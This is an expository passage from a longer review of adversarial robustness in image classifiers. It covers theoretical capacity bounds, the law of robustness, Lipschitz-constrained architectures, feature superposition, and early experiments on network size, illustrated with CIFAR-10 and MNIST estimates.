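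This finding does not contradict the accuracies that Ilyas and colleagues reported. Their definition requires only that a feature correlate with the label, and a method trained without labels is unlikely to preserve a pattern that carries no other information about the picture. But the finding weakens the suggestion that fragile features are as meaningful as robust ones and that people merely fail to notice them. Experiments on human viewers can test that suggestion more directly.

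Li and colleagues also report that networks given standard training on robust features were largely non-robust under AutoAttack. Ilyas and colleagues had tested their networks with up to 2,500 steps of PGD and one other gradient-based attack. If AutoAttack also lowers the scores of those original networks, changing the data accounts for less robustness than the 48.20% and 21.85% in the table suggest, and more of the robustness depends on the adversarial training that produced the source network.

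## How large must a network be to express a robust classifier?

Yang and colleagues proved that classifying an image by its distance to each class is robust if the classes are far enough apart. But their classifier is a formula that refers to every possible image, while a capacity limit concerns networks with a fixed number of parameters. Whether a network can compute an equivalent function, and at what size, depends on its representational capacity, not on its training.

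### Universal approximation

A network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as one likes, provided the layer has enough units. This is the universal approximation theorem, which mathematicians proved around 1990. To apply it here, one needs a robust classifier in the form of a continuous function. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, give one for two classes A and B, based on the same distances:

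$$f^*(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,B)-\mathrm{dist}(x,A)}{\mathrm{dist}(x,A)+\mathrm{dist}(x,B)}$$

The score f* is +1 on A and −1 on B. Suppose the classes are at least 2r apart and an attacker moves an image of class A by at most s, where s is less than r. The altered image lies within s of A and at least 2r − s from B, so its score is at least 1 − s/r. For CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured 2r = 0.212, and attacks are usually limited to s = 8/255, or about 0.031. If that separation holds for all images, the score of an attacked image from class A stays above 0.70. A network whose output is always within 0.70 of f* therefore classifies every attacked image correctly, and the theorem guarantees that such a network exists.

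This rules out the strongest capacity claim for ordinary networks, because some wide enough network is both accurate and robust whenever the classes are separated. If the attacker can make the classes overlap, no classifier can be both, whatever its architecture.

The theorem doesn't give a size, but Li and colleagues derive one by approximating f* piece by piece. This takes on the order of (1/(r − s))ᵈ parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, because dividing each of the d axes of the input space into about 1/(r − s) intervals produces about (1/(r − s))ᵈ cells. For CIFAR-10, that is 13.4 to the power 3,072, or about 10³⁴⁶⁰, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A network of this size is certainly sufficient, but a much smaller one might be too.

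### Training images and new images

The required size depends heavily on whether the network must be robust only around its training images or also around new ones. For N training images, Li and colleagues construct a robust ReLU network (one whose hidden units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) with about N·d parameters, again ignoring logarithmic factors. The construction works if the perturbation is less than a quarter of the distance between the classes, which is true for the CIFAR-10 figures above. N·d is then 50,000 × 3,072, or about 150 million. They also prove that some such training sets require a network size at least on the order of √(N·d), which is about 12,000. Both sizes are feasible. This is consistent with a result from Yang and colleagues, who made an ordinary WideResNet robust around nearly all CIFAR-10 images by including the test images in its training.

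For new images, Li and colleagues first assume only that the classes are separated. In the worst case, a network then needs a number of parameters exponential in d, even without attacks. Since networks of ordinary size classify clean photographs accurately, real classes must have more structure. Li and colleagues therefore add the very strong assumption that a plane separates the two classes, so a linear classifier with d + 1 parameters is perfectly accurate on clean inputs. They prove that robust classification can still require exponentially many parameters in d.

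Their proof uses nearly the same construction as Prach and Lampert's. The last coordinate reveals the label, but an attacker can erase that information, so a robust classifier must encode an arbitrary table. Here the other d − 1 coordinates each take one of K evenly spaced values, where K is about 1/(2r). This gives a grid of Kᵈ⁻¹ positions, and the table assigns +1 or −1 to each.

Prach and Lampert asked how much of the table a training set reveals. Li and colleagues ask how large a network must be to store a table that is known in full. They measure storage by the VC dimension of a family of classifiers, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For networks with n parameters, it grows no faster than about n². If networks with n parameters could handle every table, a single architecture with about n³ parameters could imitate them all, and it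 could label the whole grid in every possible way. Hence

$$K^{\,d-1}\ \lesssim\ (n^3)^2=n^6,\qquad\text{so}\qquad n\ \gtrsim\ K^{(d-1)/6}$$

Allowing mistakes at a tenth of the positions hardly helps, because the VC dimension must still be at least 0.05·Kᵈ⁻¹.

With the CIFAR-10 separation, K is 4 and the bound is about 10³⁰⁸ parameters. Unlike the figure of 10³⁴⁶⁰, this is a minimum that no design can avoid. However, it applies to the hardest tables, and Li and colleagues prove only that such tables exist. In their grid, neighbouring inputs differ by a quarter of the full range in one coordinate, yet their labels can be unrelated. If photographs were like this, changing one colour value in one pixel by a quarter of its range could easily change the correct label from ship to truck.

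The proof also extends beyond current architectures to any family of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the number of parameters. A brain has far fewer than 10³⁰⁸ connections, so if a similar limit applies to brains, people could not be robust on the theorem's data either. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low robust test accuracy because of limited expressive power rather than poor algorithms. Their theorem shows that limited expressive power can have this effect on some data, but if people really are robust, photographs are probably not data of that kind.

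Photographs also fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, most of which looks like static. A common way to model this is to assume that they lie on a manifold, a curved surface on which k numbers specify a point, with k much smaller than d. Li and colleagues show that a network size exponential in k, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent, is then sufficient. This is far smaller than a size exponential in d, but the result covers only perturbed images that also lie on the manifold. A typical adversarial perturbation adds a faint pattern that no camera would record, so the perturbed image probably lies off the manifold.

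They also prove a lower bound that is exponential in k:

$$n\ \gtrsim\ \Big(\frac{1}{2r\sqrt{d/k}}\Big)^{k/2}$$

For the CIFAR-10 values of r and d, the expression in brackets exceeds 1 only if k is above about 138. Below that, the bound is less than one parameter (ignoring a constant the theorem leaves unspecified), so it rules out no network. One published estimate of k for ImageNet, whose pictures are much larger, is about 40.

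### The law of robustness

In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) derive a much smaller requirement by considering label noise. They measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant L of the network's output, which is the most the output can change per unit of ℓ2 change in the input. If a network outputs +1 on a training image, an attacker needs a perturbation of ℓ2 length at least 1/L to bring the output down to 0, where the predicted class changes.

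Their setting has n training examples with d input values each, a network with p parameters, and labels between −1 and 1 that are partly random. Let σ² be the average variance of a label when the input is known. No function can predict this random part on new data. A function whose mean squared error on the training set is lower than σ² by some margin τ must therefore have memorised some of the noise. With high probability, every such function satisfies

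$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting n labels normally takes about n parameters. Fitting them smoothly, with L near 1, takes about n·d.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function is almost constant on random high-dimensional inputs. Suppose the inputs come from a bell curve in 3,072 dimensions, scaled so that their typical length is 1. A function with L = 1 then differs from its average by more than 0.1 on fewer than one input in two million. A smooth function is therefore very unlikely to fit random labels of +1 and −1, and the probability that it fits n of them is about e to the power −nd/L². A network with p parameters can compute roughly eᵖ meaningfully different functions (again ignoring logarithms), so one of them is likely to fit by luck only if p is at least about nd/L².

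Bubeck and Sellke also show that about n·d parameters can be enough to fit every label with a smooth function. They store every training input and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and put a smooth bump of the right sign around each input. But random inputs in high dimensions are far from one another, so a new input usually falls outside all the bumps, where the function returns 0. A function can therefore fit the training data smoothly with the required number of parameters and still be useless on new data.

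For CIFAR-10, n·d is again about 150 million. A network with 316 million parameters, which is within the range researchers now use on this dataset, has about twice that many. If the formula held with a constant of 1, it would allow L to be as low as 0.7. Adding 500 million synthetic images would raise n·d to about 1.5 trillion, nearly 5,000 times the number of parameters, and the lowest possible L to about 70.

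The count also depends on which dimension is relevant. Bubeck and Sellke hope that the pixel count can be replaced by a smaller effective dimension, like the dimension k of a manifold. The table also shows the result for an effective dimension of 40, which is an estimate for ImageNet and may not be right for CIFAR-10.

| Training images n | Dimension d | n·d | n·d relative to 316 million parameters |
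|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10⁸ | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 40 | 2.0 × 10⁶ | 0.006 |
| 500 million | 3,072 | 1.5 × 10¹² | 4,900 |
| 500 million | 40 | 2.0 × 10¹⁰ | 63 |

Bubeck and Sellke make similar estimates, which they call "highly speculative", for MNIST and ImageNet. In earlier MNIST experiments by other researchers, the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at 3 million. If MNIST has an effective dimension between 15 and 150, n·d is between 1 and 10 million, which overlaps with this range of network sizes. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke take an effective dimension about a hundred times smaller than the 200,000 pixel values and get 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 10⁸ to 10⁹. They suggest that good robust models for ImageNet may not exist yet simply because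 nobody has trained a large enough network.

This would be a practical capacity limit, but the estimate depends heavily on the dimension assumed for the data. The same paper cites the effective dimension of 40 for ImageNet. With 14 million images, that gives 560 million parameters, a size that robust networks had already reached. Bubeck and Sellke point out that such estimates of dimension may not suit their theorem, because a manifold that is small in extent behaves as if it had a higher dimension. Until someone settles which dimension applies, we can't use the law to determine whether networks are large enough or a hundred times too small.

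### What follows from the law

The law constrains only networks that fit their training labels more closely than the noise allows. A network trained on 500 million images need not fit them that closely, and Bubeck and Sellke note that the law does not apply if training stops at the noise level. The large requirement in the table means that a network of this size could not memorise the noise in all those labels and remain smooth, not that more data makes networks less robust. Nakkiran's experiment with wrongly labelled black and white images showed the same danger on a small scale.

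The benchmark also allows L to be much larger than 1. Pixel values in CIFAR-10 typically differ from their average by about 0.25, so a picture is about 0.25 × √3,072, or 14, from the average picture in ℓ2 norm. The law assumes inputs scaled so that this distance is about 1. On that scale, the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 becomes 0.036, and L = 28 is low enough to resist perturbations of that size. The requirement nd/L² then drops from 150 million parameters to about 200,000. With the synthetic images, it is about 2 billion.

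These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because they set the unknown constant in the formula to 1. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves a version with explicit constants, in which the lower bound on L is the square root in that formula multiplied by τ/512, where τ is the margin. Even with τ = 1, this theorem forces L above 1 on CIFAR-10 only for networks with fewer than about 600 parameters. Peter did not try to optimise the constant, so the true threshold may be far higher, but nobody has proved that it is near 150 million.

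The assumption of isoperimetry also matters. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) replaces it with the much weaker condition that the inputs are bounded. The paper gives a bound on L of order √(n/p), without the factor d, and another of order n^(1/d), which does not depend on p. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.0035 with 50,000 images and 1.0065 with 500 million, so the second bound hardly constrains L. The need for n·d parameters thus depends on photographs being spread out roughly as isoperimetry describes. Peter shows that somewhat weaker concentration is enough, and that the data can also be a mixture of several concentrated groups, which seems closer to a collection of photographs in ten classes.

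Bubeck and Sellke limit the size of the weights in their theorem because one parameter with enough digits could otherwise encode a huge table. They construct a three-layer network that uses a parameter this way. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves that two-layer ReLU networks cannot do this, and that the law holds for them up to a logarithmic factor without any limit on the weights.

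A classifier's Lipschitz constant can also be a misleading measure of robustness, because multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes L ten times larger without changing any answer. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures robustness by the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the answer changes. It shows that a classifier that fits noisy labels needs about n·d parameters to keep this distance large, so the law is not just a result of how the scores are scaled.

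Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness. Peter cites a 2023 result by Bombari and colleagues on networks whose first layer is random and never trained. In their setting, these networks remain non-robust at every size, while another idealised kind of network becomes robust once p reaches about n·d.

Robust accuracy is measured on new images, whereas the law relates smoothness to the fit on training images. Bubeck and Sellke describe the link between them as an open problem. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) proves that a smooth function that memorises noise must have a higher robust loss on new data than on its training data. But its bound on L for general data is again of order n^(1/d), which is almost uninformative for images with thousands of pixel values.

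### How the cost of memorisation grows with the radius

The perturbation radius matters as much as the amount of data. *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025) studies how many parameters a ReLU network needs to fit any N training points and keep the same answer within a given ℓ2 radius of each. The paper divides this radius by half the distance between the closest two points with different labels, and calls the ratio ρ. At ρ = 1, the regions around those two points touch, so no continuous function can succeed.

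Ordinary memorisation needs about √N parameters, plus those that connect the inputs, and the same number is enough for robust memorisation when ρ is at most 1/(5N√d). As ρ increases beyond that, the number that is enough grows in proportion to √ρ until ρ reaches 1/(5√d), and then in proportion to ρ⁴. The following table gives the results for N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors.

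| Ratio ρ | Parameters needed for the hardest dataset | Parameters that are always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00000007 | 3,300 | 3,300 |
| 0.0036 | 3,400 | 25,000 |
| 0.1 | 98,000 | 47 million |
| 0.3 | 850,000 | 3.8 billion |

In the second row, the network may also make errors in an arbitrarily small part of each protected region. The figure of 3.8 billion is larger than Li and colleagues' 150 million partly because Kim and colleagues count every entry in the weight matrices, including zeros, while Li and colleagues count only the connections in use.

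The minimum network size includes a minimum width for the first layer. Kim and colleagues consider a dataset with one point at the origin and one point at distance 1 along each of the d axes, where the origin has a different label from the rest. A first layer with m units computes only m combinations of the d inputs, so it loses any difference between inputs that doesn't change those combinations. If m is small, the layer loses most of the difference between the origin and at least one other point. An attacker can then move that point and the origin until the first layer gives the same output for both, so no later layer can tell them apart. To prevent this, m must be at least ρ²d.

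The CIFAR-10 figures under ℓ∞ give a ratio of about 0.3, and Kim and colleagues extend the width bound to that norm. A first layer would therefore need at least 276 units to handle every dataset with this ratio, which current networks can easily meet. The number of parameters that is always enough is much larger, and the number needed for the hardest dataset lies between these bounds. Like the training-set result of Li and colleagues, these bounds concern memorisation, so they put no upper limit on the size needed for new images.

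### Architectures that cannot express some robust functions

The strongest capacity claim holds for some networks that researchers build to be robust. Researchers design these networks to have a limited Lipschitz constant, which guarantees that no attack within a certain radius can change the answer. The usual method is to limit each layer separately. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network cannot either, which makes it 1-Lipschitz.

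The ordinary universal approximation theorem does not cover such networks, because it lets the weights grow without limit. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) show that no ReLU network with this limit in the ℓ2 norm can compute the absolute value |x|, although |x| is itself 1-Lipschitz. An unrestricted network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the weights (1, −1) that enter the two units have length √2, as do the weights (1, 1) that leave them. Dividing both sets of weights by √2 to satisfy the limit gives |x|/2, which has half the required slope.

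Adding layers does not help. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input, so its slope there is zero. A network can keep a slope of 1 everywhere only if every unit that affects the output stays positive, which makes the network linear. Anil and colleagues prove this for every activation function that acts on one unit at a time, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz. In their experiments, restricted ReLU networks kept most of their units positive and lost much of their ability to compute non-linear functions.

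Anil and colleagues solve the problem by changing the activation function. Their function, GroupSort, sorts the values within small groups of units instead of setting negative values to zero. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so no slope is lost. For |x|, the network computes x/√2 and −x/√2, sorts them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, multiplies both by 1/√2, and subtracts the smaller from the larger, which gives exactly |x|. They prove that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function if the limit on each layer uses the ℓ∞ norm.

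In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022), Zhang and colleagues found a more severe limit under ℓ∞ perturbations. They consider inputs of d zeros and ones whose label depends only on the number of ones, such as whether the ones are in the majority. Any two different inputs differ by 1 in some position, so a suitable classifier can be robust up to a fixed radius, however large d is. But for every non-constant rule of this kind, they construct a dataset on which no standard Lipschitz network can guarantee a radius above 1/(2d). For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, this maximum is about 0.0006, while the usual perturbation limit is 0.1.

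The majority rule shows where the factor d comes from. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the absolute values of the weights into a unit can add up to at most 1. A unit that counts ones must therefore average its inputs, and a single extra one changes the average of d inputs by only 1/d. Sorting also avoids this reduction. The middle value in the sorted list jumps from 0 to 1 when the ones become the majority, but changing every input by at most s changes the middle value by at most s.

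Guaranteeing that a network can express every 1-Lipschitz function may still require many layers. Ordinary universal approximation needs only two layers, but *Universal Lipschitz Approximation in Bounded Depth Neural Networks* (2019) notes that nobody had yet proved a similar result for Lipschitz networks with any fixed number of layers. An alternative to replacing ReLU is to have each layer add a correction to its input instead of replacing it. According to *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025), ReLU networks built this way can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function.

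Anil and colleagues also found that GroupSort networks consistently did better than ReLU networks under the same restriction. In these cases, the architecture was clearly the obstacle, and changing it helped. But the adversarially trained WideResNets and Swin transformers at the top of the RobustBench leaderboard don't have this restriction on their weights, so these results do not explain those models' errors.

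### From the worst case to photographs

The large lower bounds all rely on labels that follow no pattern. Li and colleagues use an arbitrary table, Bubeck and Sellke use random noise, and Kim and colleagues require a network that can fit any dataset. Photographs are far more regular. A network that exploits this regularity can store a rule instead of a table, so its size depends on how complicated the rule is. Nobody has a mathematical description of photographs precise enough to calculate that size.

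The upper bounds are probably much too high for photographs, because they come from networks that store every training image or divide the whole input space into cells. A single trained network that was as accurate and robust as a person would give a much better upper bound, but none exists. Failed networks cannot provide a lower bound, because there are always parameter settings that nobody has tried.

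A proof that a robust network of moderate size exists would not show that anyone can train it, because finding the right parameters may be computationally infeasible. Bubeck and Sellke suspect a version of their law might hold without label noise, but they expect proving it would require studying how learning algorithms behave as well as which functions a network can represent.

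## Does storing many features in few dimensions make networks fragile?

The size bounds in the previous section rely on worst-case data and do not explain what goes wrong inside a network that is too small. One possible explanation is superposition, which means storing more features in a layer than it has dimensions. A layer with 20 dimensions can hold 20 features at right angles to one another. It can hold 100 if their directions overlap, but then changing one feature also shifts the readings of others. An attacker may be able to exploit this effect, called interference.

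In this literature, a feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, that a network represents as a direction in its activations. Unlike the useful features of Ilyas and colleagues, it doesn't have to predict the label.

### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied a network small enough to understand completely. Its input x is a list of n features. Each feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then tries to reconstruct it:

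$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h+b)$$

Column i of W is the direction in which the layer stores feature i. The transpose of W reads the feature back by projecting h onto that direction. Training adjusts W and the bias b to minimise the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by the importance of each feature.

With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the trained network stores the two most important features at right angles and ignores the rest. At 80% sparsity it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stores all five, arranged as a pentagon. Sparse features are rarely active together, so they seldom interfere, and the ReLU removes any interference that is negative. Without the ReLU, the network never stores more features than there are dimensions.

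Three features fit evenly into two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]0&\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}&-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}1&-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&1&-\tfrac12\\[2pt]-\tfrac12&-\tfrac12&1\end{pmatrix}$$

With b = 0, the network reconstructs the input (1, 0, 0) perfectly, because the ReLU turns the two unwanted readings of −0.5 into zeros. If an attacker raises the second and third features by 0.1 each, h moves from (1, 0) to (0.9, 0), exactly as if the first feature had fallen by 0.1, and the output becomes (0.9, 0, 0). The first output drops even though its input stayed the same, while the other two outputs remain at 0.

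The more crowded a layer is, the more an attacker can exploit interference between features. If n feature directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget can move one output √(n/m) times as far as in a layer without overlap, as long as the ReLU is not at zero. The factor is about 1.2 for three features in two dimensions and 2.2 for 100 features in 20. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker gains much more. With 100 features in 20 dimensions, each feature interferes with every other at a strength of about 0.2. Changing the other 99 features by 0.05 each, with the right signs, can therefore move a given feature's output by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or about 1, which is its entire range. Ordinary inputs almost never combine features in this way, so the network still performs well on them.

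Elhage and colleagues attacked their trained models with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They point out that unlimited data might not make the models less vulnerable, since superposition is the best solution for sparse data in a model of that width.

A narrow layer can still be robust if it stores only as many features as it has dimensions, at right angles to each other, and drops the rest. Limited width therefore forces a choice between storing more features and resisting attacks, and ordinary training rewards storing more features. This tradeoff would also explain why robust models lose clean accuracy. But Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

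### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used the same kind of model, with 100 features and 20 dimensions, to test whether superposition affects vulnerability to attack and vice versa. They first varied superposition by training 30 models on data of different sparsity. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing the sparsity also changes the data used to test the attack, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs that an attacker can exploit.

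They then used adversarial training to vary robustness, with half of the loss coming from attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained models were more robust and had fewer features per dimension. These models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so it probably also matters which features overlap.

The measure of superposition leaves some doubt about this result. It is the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of dimensions, and it gives the correct number of features per dimension only if every stored direction has a length of about 1. Adversarial training might shorten the directions without removing any, which would lower both the measure and the network's sensitivity.

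In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) counted a feature as dropped if its vector had shrunk almost to zero. Adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels he tested, although he chose those levels because the effect was consistent there. In another experiment, he gave 30 strong features values up to 6 and 70 weak features values up to 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 weak features every time, while the ordinary models dropped none at the two higher sparsity levels.

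Elimadi equates the weak features with the non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues. But his attack budget was a tenth of the average input length. At 90% sparsity, that is about 0.9, more than four times the largest value of a weak feature. The attacker could erase several weak features at once, so it is unsurprising that the network stopped storing them. The experiment still shows that a network can become robust by discarding information instead of storing it more cleanly.

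Gorton and Lewis studied real image classifiers, using ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet with ℓ2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. Nobody knows the true features of such networks, so they trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

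They state that they have no way to control superposition in real models, so they could not test whether reducing it makes a classifier robust. The autoencoder's error is also an indirect measure of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that nobody has ruled out other reasons for the lower error. For example, adversarial training might make activations less varied without changing how much the features overlap.

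Gorton and Lewis also counted how many of the autoencoder's directions were active in the last stage of the network. The average was 126 for clean images and 351 for images attacked with PGD. This increase would be expected if attacks work by activating many interfering features at once, but any input unlike the training images could also cause it.

### A different count of features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, obtained a conflicting result with a different measure. They also trained sparse autoencoders, but calculated each direction's share pᵢ of the total activation and converted the shares into an effective number of features:

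$$F=e^{H(p)},\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

Four directions with equal shares of the activation give F = 4. If one has 70% and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. The measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons. In toy models, this measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true value.

Bereska and colleagues found that, by this measure, adversarial training sometimes increased the number of features while making the network more robust. The number rose on simple tasks when the network had capacity to spare, and fell on complex tasks or in small networks. This pattern held for several architectures, including ResNet-18, and for datasets including MNIST and CIFAR-10. They conclude that the pattern contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

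The contradiction may be weaker than it looks. F also rises when a network uses the same features more evenly, and a count of features does not measure how strongly they interfere. A network with unused dimensions can add features without any overlap. The increases are therefore compatible with harmful interference, but they rule out the claim that robust networks always store fewer features. They also suggest that a robust network uses extra capacity when it has some.

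### Attacks on image classifiers

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem of unknown features by studying the last layer of a classifier, which has one known direction per class. The network's score for a class is the projection of the activations onto that class's direction.

They began with an artificial task in which each input lists evidence for k classes and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A linear network squeezes the list into m dimensions, h = Wₑx, and then scores each class c along a direction w_c. The ℓ2 perturbation δ that most increases the score of class t relative to class s is

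$$\delta\ \propto\ W_e^{\top}(w_t-w_s)$$

If the class directions overlap, this perturbation also changes the evidence for classes other than s and t. PGD, which doesn't use the formula, found nearly the same perturbations (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is an exact match).

In this task the correct label can be recalculated after an attack, so Stevinson and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. When there were as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, robust accuracy fell steadily as the number of classes per dimension increased. An independent replication in 2026 found the same trend. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 100% for two classes to about 19% for eight.

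Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on photographs, with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. The results for CIFAR-10 were as follows:

| Width of the inserted layer | Clean accuracy | Average overlap between class directions | Correlation between overlap and attack pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
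| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

An attack can change the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The last column compares these changes with how much each class overlaps with the direction of the attack. In the narrowest networks, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse", much as the overlaps predicted.

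Widening the layer from 2 to 10 dimensions removed four fifths of the overlap, but Shi and colleagues report that robust accuracy stayed low and roughly flat. It should have risen considerably if this overlap were the main source of fragility. Overlap between classes seems to affect which perturbations fool the network on photographs more than whether any do. Earlier layers may still contain harmful interference, since they probably represent far more than ten features, but this experiment did not measure it.

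Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary. An artificial task from Tsipras and colleagues supports their caution. The averaging classifier in that task is fragile even though it stores only one quantity, which has nothing to overlap with.

### The objection from deep, narrow networks

Critics of the superposition account argue that if narrow layers force features to overlap, a deep, narrow network should be less robust than a shallow, wide one with the same accuracy and number of parameters. Huang and colleagues found the reverse in 2022.

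One reply is that narrow layers need not increase superposition overall, because two networks that learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons should have similar amounts of it. The critics answer that each layer must pass on enough information to classify the image, so a narrow layer must still carry more information per neuron.

But networks with equal numbers of parameters can have different numbers of neurons. In a fully connected network, the parameter count grows roughly with the depth times the square of the width. Four layers of 1,000 neurons and sixteen layers of 500 both have about 4 million parameters, but the deep network has 8,000 neurons and the shallow one 4,000. The deep network has more room if each feature is needed in only a few layers, but if every layer has to carry all the features, each of its layers must fit them into half as many neurons. Huang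 and colleagues' finding therefore counts against the account only in the second case. Determining which case holds would require measuring how much features overlap in both kinds of network.

### Would wider layers or sparser codes help?

If this account explains why networks fall short of human vision, then human vision must store its features with less harmful overlap, perhaps because the brain has more neurons or uses a smaller share of them at a time. None of these experiments involved people or brains, so they test the account only in networks.

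In the toy model, when there are many more features than dimensions, doubling a layer's width doubles the number of features the network stores. The features stay just as crowded, so the network should stay just as vulnerable. Wider layers should help only once the network runs out of features worth storing, or if training penalises interference.

Training can also leave much of a wide layer unused. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers with 384 dimensions and no inserted narrow layer, using different amounts of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. As weight decay increased, the number of dimensions that accounted for 95% of the variation in activations fell from 29 to 6. The correlation between overlap and attack pattern rose from 0.14 to 0.79, just as it had risen in the networks they narrowed.

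Adversarial training penalises interference, so width should matter more in adversarially trained networks. An extra dimension would let the network keep a feature it would otherwise drop, which could improve both clean and robust accuracy. But there is no sign that a shortage of dimensions for the classes themselves limits today's robust models. The top CIFAR-10 model on the leaderboard has 1,024 dimensions in its last layer for only ten classes, and attacks still lower its accuracy considerably. Any harmful crowding would have to be among the many features the network uses to compute its class scores.

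Sparsity could increase or reduce superposition. In the toy model, sparser features in the data lead to more superposition. But a network could also have many more neurons and use only a few for each input, as mixture-of-experts models do by activating only some of their parts at a time. Each feature could then have its own neuron with little extra computation, and Elhage and colleagues predicted that such models would have less superposition. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this prediction. The closest experiment they describe is by Kong and colleagues (2026), who split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of non-zero weights fixed. This improved ordinary accuracy on several kinds of network, but splitting the neurons at random worked almost as well, and they reported no gains in resistance to attack.

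## Do larger models and more training data close the gap?

If adversarial training makes a network drop useful features because it lacks capacity, a larger network should be able to keep more of them and become both more accurate and more robust. Researchers have tested the effect of size since 2017 by training networks of different sizes against the same attack.

### Early experiments with size

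*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave a geometric reason to expect that robust networks must be larger. The perturbed versions of an image allowed by an ℓ∞ limit fill a box around it. A straight line that separates two groups of images may still cut through the boxes around them. A robust boundary then has to bend around the boxes, which requires a network with more capacity.

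Madry et al. tested whether larger networks are more robust, using MNIST digits and an attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their smallest network had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 64 units, and they repeatedly doubled these sizes. Even the small networks could classify unaltered digits accurately after ordinary training. But when they were trained on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), they gave the same answer for every image. Larger networks learned to resist the attack, and their loss on altered images kept falling as they grew. Bubeck and Sellke later tried to explain why robust accuracy jumped suddenly in these experiments.

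A network that gives every digit a probability of one tenth has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, and no perturbation can raise it. Training will settle on this constant answer if every other setting it can reach has a higher loss under attack. Mądry and colleagues blamed the network's small capacity, and it may be true that none of its parameter settings achieves a loss below 2.3 under attack. But better settings may exist, with training getting stuck at the constant answer before it finds them. Doubling the network's size could fix either problem.

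Madry et al. (2018) compared a ResNet with a version ten times wider on CIFAR-10. Their robust network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack, and they expected larger networks to do better.

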